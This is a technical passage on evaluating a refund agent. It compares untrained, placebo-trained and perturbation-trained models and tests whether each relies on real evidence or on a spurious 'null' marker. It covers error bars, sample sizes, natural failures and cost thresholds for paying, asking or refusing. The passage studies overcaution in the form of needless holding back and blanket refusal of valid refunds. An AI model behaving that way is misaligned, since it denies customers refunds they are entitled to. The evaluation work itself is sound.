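The closest precedent is a method for detecting unwanted changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should not differ. Kaplan then trains copies of the model on data containing known shares of harmful advice to see how small a change the test can detect, and compares them with a copy trained on correct advice. When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports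 how large a change it could have missed.

### The order of work

1. Scan the training data for giveaways, with the decisive evidence hidden. This takes minutes and can save a whole training run, so it comes first. Repeat the scan after every repair.
2. Train the main agent and its placebo twin, and keep a copy of the untrained model.
3. Run a pilot on about 30 tasks. Test the untrained model twice to confirm that the difference is close to zero, and use the results to estimate how many tasks the full test needs.
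4. Test all three models in the four conditions.
5. Test them on damage from a different generator and on kinds of damage that training left out.
6. Test them on natural failures. These are scarce and expensive to label, and once developers have used them to decide what to change, they no longer provide a fresh test.

The reasoning setting should match the one customers will get. In one of Kaplan's models, reasoning before answering hid almost all of the change caused by harmful training, and the change reappeared when Kaplan switched reasoning off.

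### The four conditions for three models

Suppose the scan finds the "null" and the developers repair the generator. But a fifth of the damaged records come from an older batch whose records still end in "null", and nobody repeats the scan.

The shop writes 200 base tasks, each with one customer, one order and one request. Every task has one version for each of the four conditions. Each model attempts each version five times, which makes 4,000 runs per model. The table shows how often each model holds back.

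| Model | Field present, no "null": $w(0,0)$ | Field missing, no "null": $w(1,0)$ | Field present, "null": $w(0,1)$ | Field missing, "null": $w(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4% | 30% | 6% | 34% |
| Placebo-trained | 5% | 42% | 6% | 43% |
| Perturbation-trained | 6% | 74% | 20% | 94% |

The evidence effect $E$, the signature effect $S$ and the interaction $J$ follow from these rates. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

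| Model | $E$ | $S$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Placebo-trained | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.43) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Perturbation-trained | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.76) | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |

The perturbation-trained agent relies mostly on the evidence, but the "null" also makes it more cautious, raising false caution on good records from 6% to 20%. The placebo-trained model shows no such effect. If the shop decided in advance to ignore signature effects below 5 points, it can treat that model's effect as negligible, because the whole interval is within that limit.

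On records without the "null", the difference between hits and false caution is 0.26 for the untrained model, 0.37 after placebo training and 0.68 after perturbation training. Placebo training therefore accounts for 0.11 of the 0.42 gain, which leaves 0.31 to attribute to learning about the evidence.

The margin of error on that 0.31 is about 0.07 if the shop pairs the two trained models' results task by task, and 0.09 if it compares only their averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction "free" because pairing needs no extra data. Averaging over several evaluation runs reduces the margin further. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. None of these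 margins includes variation between training runs.

### Where the error bars come from

The shop wants to know how the agent will handle future refunds, not just these 200. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general. For the more general claim, the base task is the unit of analysis:

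1. For each task, average the five runs in each of the four versions.
2. Calculate that task's own signature effect, $S_i$, from the four averages.
3. Take the mean of the 200 values of $S_i$ and their standard deviation, which is 0.26 for the perturbation-trained agent.
4. Divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{200}$ to get a standard error of 0.018, and multiply by 1.96 to get a margin of 0.036.

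If the shop instead counted the 1,000 runs in each condition as independent, the margin would shrink to 0.021. With intervals that narrow, an agent whose signature effect averaged zero but varied as much between tasks would seem to have a real effect about 25% of the time, rather than 5%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found an error of similar size when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling the runs made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a single rate, the correct interval is wider than the pooled one by a factor of

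$$\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1.95. The margin on the 74% in the table of rates is therefore about 5 points, not 3.

Pooling can also make an interval too wide. For the untrained model's signature effect, the pooled margin is 0.023, but the correct margin is 0.017. The "null" hardly affects that model, so comparing versions of the same task cancels out most of the differences between tasks.

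The base task is the right unit only if the tasks are independent. If the shop wrote them from 20 templates, with ten tasks from each, and their signature effects had a correlation of 0.2 within a template, the margin of 0.036 would grow to 0.060. The increase can be larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), scores based on 100 school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates.

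### How many tasks the test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. Adapted to the signature effect, it is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is how much the true effect varies between tasks, $\sigma^2$ is the noise from running each version once, and $K$ is the number of runs per version. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, $(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2$ is 7.85. Suppose the pilot gives $\omega^2=0.060$ and $\sigma^2=0.035$. The table shows what the shop needs to detect a signature effect of 10 points.

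| Runs per version | Base tasks | Total runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 300 |
| 2 | 61 | 488 |
| 5 | 53 | 1,060 |
| 20 | 49 | 3,920 |

Even with unlimited runs, the shop would need 48 tasks. If it treated runs as independent when planning, it would conclude that 19 tasks with five runs each were enough. A correct analysis of 19 tasks would detect a 10-point effect only 39% of the time.

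Detecting the interaction takes more data than detecting the signature effect, because its standard deviation across tasks is 0.52, twice as large. A 10-point interaction takes about 210 tasks to detect. The 200 base tasks are nearly enough, and they also allow separate results for each reason to hold back.

The best number of runs per task depends on what a task costs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give it as $\sqrt{\sigma^2c_p/(\omega^2c_g)}$, where $c_p$ is the cost of writing and checking a task and $c_g$ is the cost of running its four versions once. Five runs is best if $c_p$ is 43 times $c_g$. If tasks cost less than that, the shop should write more of them and run each less often.

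With only one run per version, the shop could not separate the agent's randomness from differences between tasks, and that randomness can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. Each agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation.

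### Reading the pattern

| Result | Likely explanation | Next test | Change to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ high, $S$ near zero, little false caution | The agent uses the evidence | Natural failures, sorted by cause | None yet |
| $S$ high, $E$ near zero | It uses the signature | Remove the generator's marks one at a time | Repair the generator, and add good records with the mark and faulty ones without it |
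| $E$ and $S$ similar, $J$ strongly positive | It needs both | Faulty records from another generator | Add faulty records without the mark |
| All four rates high, $E$ and $S$ near zero | Blanket refusal | Compare $d'$ before and after training | Add good records, including some where the proof takes work to find |
| Trained and placebo models improve equally | General effect of training | Repeat both with new random seeds | Vary the damage to the evidence, and keep the placebo for comparison |
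| $E$ high on familiar damage, few hits on other kinds | Narrow transfer | Add the generator's marks to the missed cases | Add more kinds of damage, and keep one kind for testing |

An agent can fit more than one row. The shop's agent mostly fits the row for evidence use, but its signature effect of 0.17 means that a repair is needed too. The $S_i$ values have a standard deviation of 0.26, whereas run-to-run noise alone would give about 0.08, so the "null" changes the agent's choice much more in some tasks than in others. The developers should read the tasks with the largest effects, then rebuild the old batch of records.

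### High on the generator's damage, low on natural failures

Staff then find 60 natural failures and match each with a sound record. The agent holds back on 27 of the failures (45%) and on 4 of the sound records (7%). In the four conditions, it held back on 74% of the faulty records without the "null".

With only 60 cases, the method for calculating the interval matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the normal approximation gives error bars that are too small for samples below a few hundred. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, doesn't solve this. In tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals, which use a simple formula for proportions, contained it close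 to 95% of the time. For 27 out of 60, or 45%, the Wilson interval runs from 33% to 58%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 74%.

A signature could explain the gap, but so could narrow training. The shop starts with the causes:

| Cause of the natural failure | Agent held back |
|---|---|
| Return field missing because a scanner was offline | 16 of 20 |
| Return belongs to another order | 8 of 25 |
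| Refund goes to a stranger's bank account | 3 of 15 |

The agent does about as well on missing fields as it did in the four conditions, although all 20 cases come from the same morning and may be unusually alike. The problem is mostly in the other two causes, which training didn't include.

Next, the shop runs the generator on copies of those 40 records, adding its marks without changing the evidence. The agent now holds back on 17 of them, up from 11. If missing marks were the main explanation, the rate should have risen to nearly 94%, but it reached only 43%. The marks explain some of the gap, but most of it remains.

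To find out whether the agent recognises the problem, the shop can first check the tool logs to confirm that the agent opened the relevant records. It can then show the agent the same records in a new conversation and ask only whose order the scan belongs to, or whose name is on the bank account. Zhang and colleagues used direct questions like these to separate recognising evidence from using it.

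Suppose the agent answers correctly in 37 of the 40 cases. The training data should then include returns from other orders and refunds to strangers' accounts, each paired with a sound record, and training should reward the agent for what it does after reading them. If the agent had got most of the cases wrong, it would first need practice at comparing records. Either way, the shop needs new natural failures to test the retrained agent.

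### Setting the threshold by cost

How cautious the agent should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop \$60, a question to a colleague costs \$3 and always settles the matter, and refusing a valid refund costs \$40 in lost business. Let $p$ be the probability that the refund is justified. The expected costs are

$$\text{pay: } 60(1-p), \qquad \text{ask: } 3, \qquad \text{refuse: } 40p.$$

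Paying is cheapest when $60(1-p)<3$, or $p>0.95$. Refusing is cheapest when $40p<3$, or $p<0.075$. The agent should ask when $p$ is between the two thresholds. If a wrong payment for a laptop costs the shop \$300, the threshold for paying rises to 0.99.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for acting in *Act or Escalate?*: one minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. They found that the thresholds eight models actually used varied widely, even within a model family. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask at an accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5-nano only at 91%. The shop therefore has to measure its agent's threshold rather than assume it.

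The same costs are useful for deciding whether to deploy the agent. Suppose one request in 200 lacks support, the agent asks a question whenever it acts cautiously, and no record ends in "null". The table gives the expected cost of 10,000 requests.

| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong refunds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0 | 50 | \$3,000 |
| Untrained | 413 | 35 | \$3,339 |
| Placebo-trained | 519 | 29 | \$3,296 |
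| Perturbation-trained | 634 | 13 | \$2,682 |

Only the perturbation-trained agent is cheaper than paying everyone, and its advantage disappears if a question costs more than about \$3.50. If a software update added "null" to every record, the agent's cost would rise to about \$6,300, mostly because it would ask needless questions. With the rates from the natural failures, it would cost about \$3,700. The shop should therefore retrain the agent before deploying it, even though the results from the four conditions alone would favour deployment.

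Telling the agent how bad each outcome would be may not be enough to set its threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with instructions to answer only above a stated probability of being right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated probability from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. So frequent abstention doesn't show that an agent is weighing how bad each outcome would be.

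Larger reasoning models respond better. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. They also trained a smaller model to write out the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly in almost every case, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But the prompts supplied the probability of being right, whereas an order record doesn't state how likely it is that a refund is justified. Without that figure, the model made up some probabilities, and its accuracy fell to about 84%.

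Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) did this for robots by combining a language model's repeated answers with its ratings of risk and ambiguity, then converting them into probabilities. A separate rule used a table of penalties to decide whether to act, ask or refuse. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household tasks like those used to fit it, it incurred lower penalties than the alternatives in all 18 comparisons, but in new settings the advantage was clear in only 9 of 18. It also needed eleven model outputs per decision. The shop would have to fit the probabilities on its own records and check them again on natural failures, because a gate fitted to the generator's records could also learn to rely on the "null".
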